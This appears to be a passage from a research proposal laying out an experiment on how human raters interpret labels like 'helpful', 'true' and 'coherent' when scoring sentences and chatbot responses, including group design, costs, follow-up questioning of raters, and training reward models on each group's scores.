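| Label | "Makes sense", "coherent", "true", "correct" or "helpful" |
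| Instructions | The label alone, or with a written definition |
| Setting | A sentence alone, or the same sentence in a response to a user |
| Content | Sound, factually wrong, contradictory or empty |
| Grammar | Simple or complex |

Each rater would use only one label, with one kind of instructions and in one setting, which makes 20 groups. Each rater would see only one of the eight versions of each statement. With 60 people per group, the study would need 1,200 people and produce 48,000 ratings. At 50 cents each, the price Ghafouri and colleagues use in an example, the ratings would cost $24,000. Comparing the two settings would also show how far findings about single sentences apply to chatbot responses.

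After a rater scores a text, the experimenter would point out its defect and ask for a second score. If someone lowers their score for "Caffeine leaves the body within an hour" only after learning that it is false, they probably missed the error or didn't know the fact at first. If they accept that it is false but don't change the score, the label probably doesn't cover factual errors for them. People may also lower a score just because someone drew attention to the text, so the experimenter should point out something harmless in other texts for comparison.

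Raters would then explain the label in their own words. Two researchers who hadn't seen the scores would sort the explanations and use them to predict each person's choices between new pairs of responses, such as a curt one and a warm one. If the predictions were no better than guesses, the explanations would be poor evidence of how people used the word. The written definitions would help separate disputes about meaning from disputes about value, since only disputes about meaning should disappear once people read that "helpful" means informative. Repeating a tenth of the ratings a few days later would show how many change without new instructions.

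The last step would be to train a reward model on each group's scores. In the hate speech experiment by Kern and colleagues, the majority labels from different layouts agreed with an alpha of 0.48 to 0.60. Models trained on those labels agreed more closely, at 0.75 to 0.84, probably because training averaged out some of the raters' noise. Differences between raters' meanings might shrink in the same way, and comparing the reward models would show which differences remain after training.
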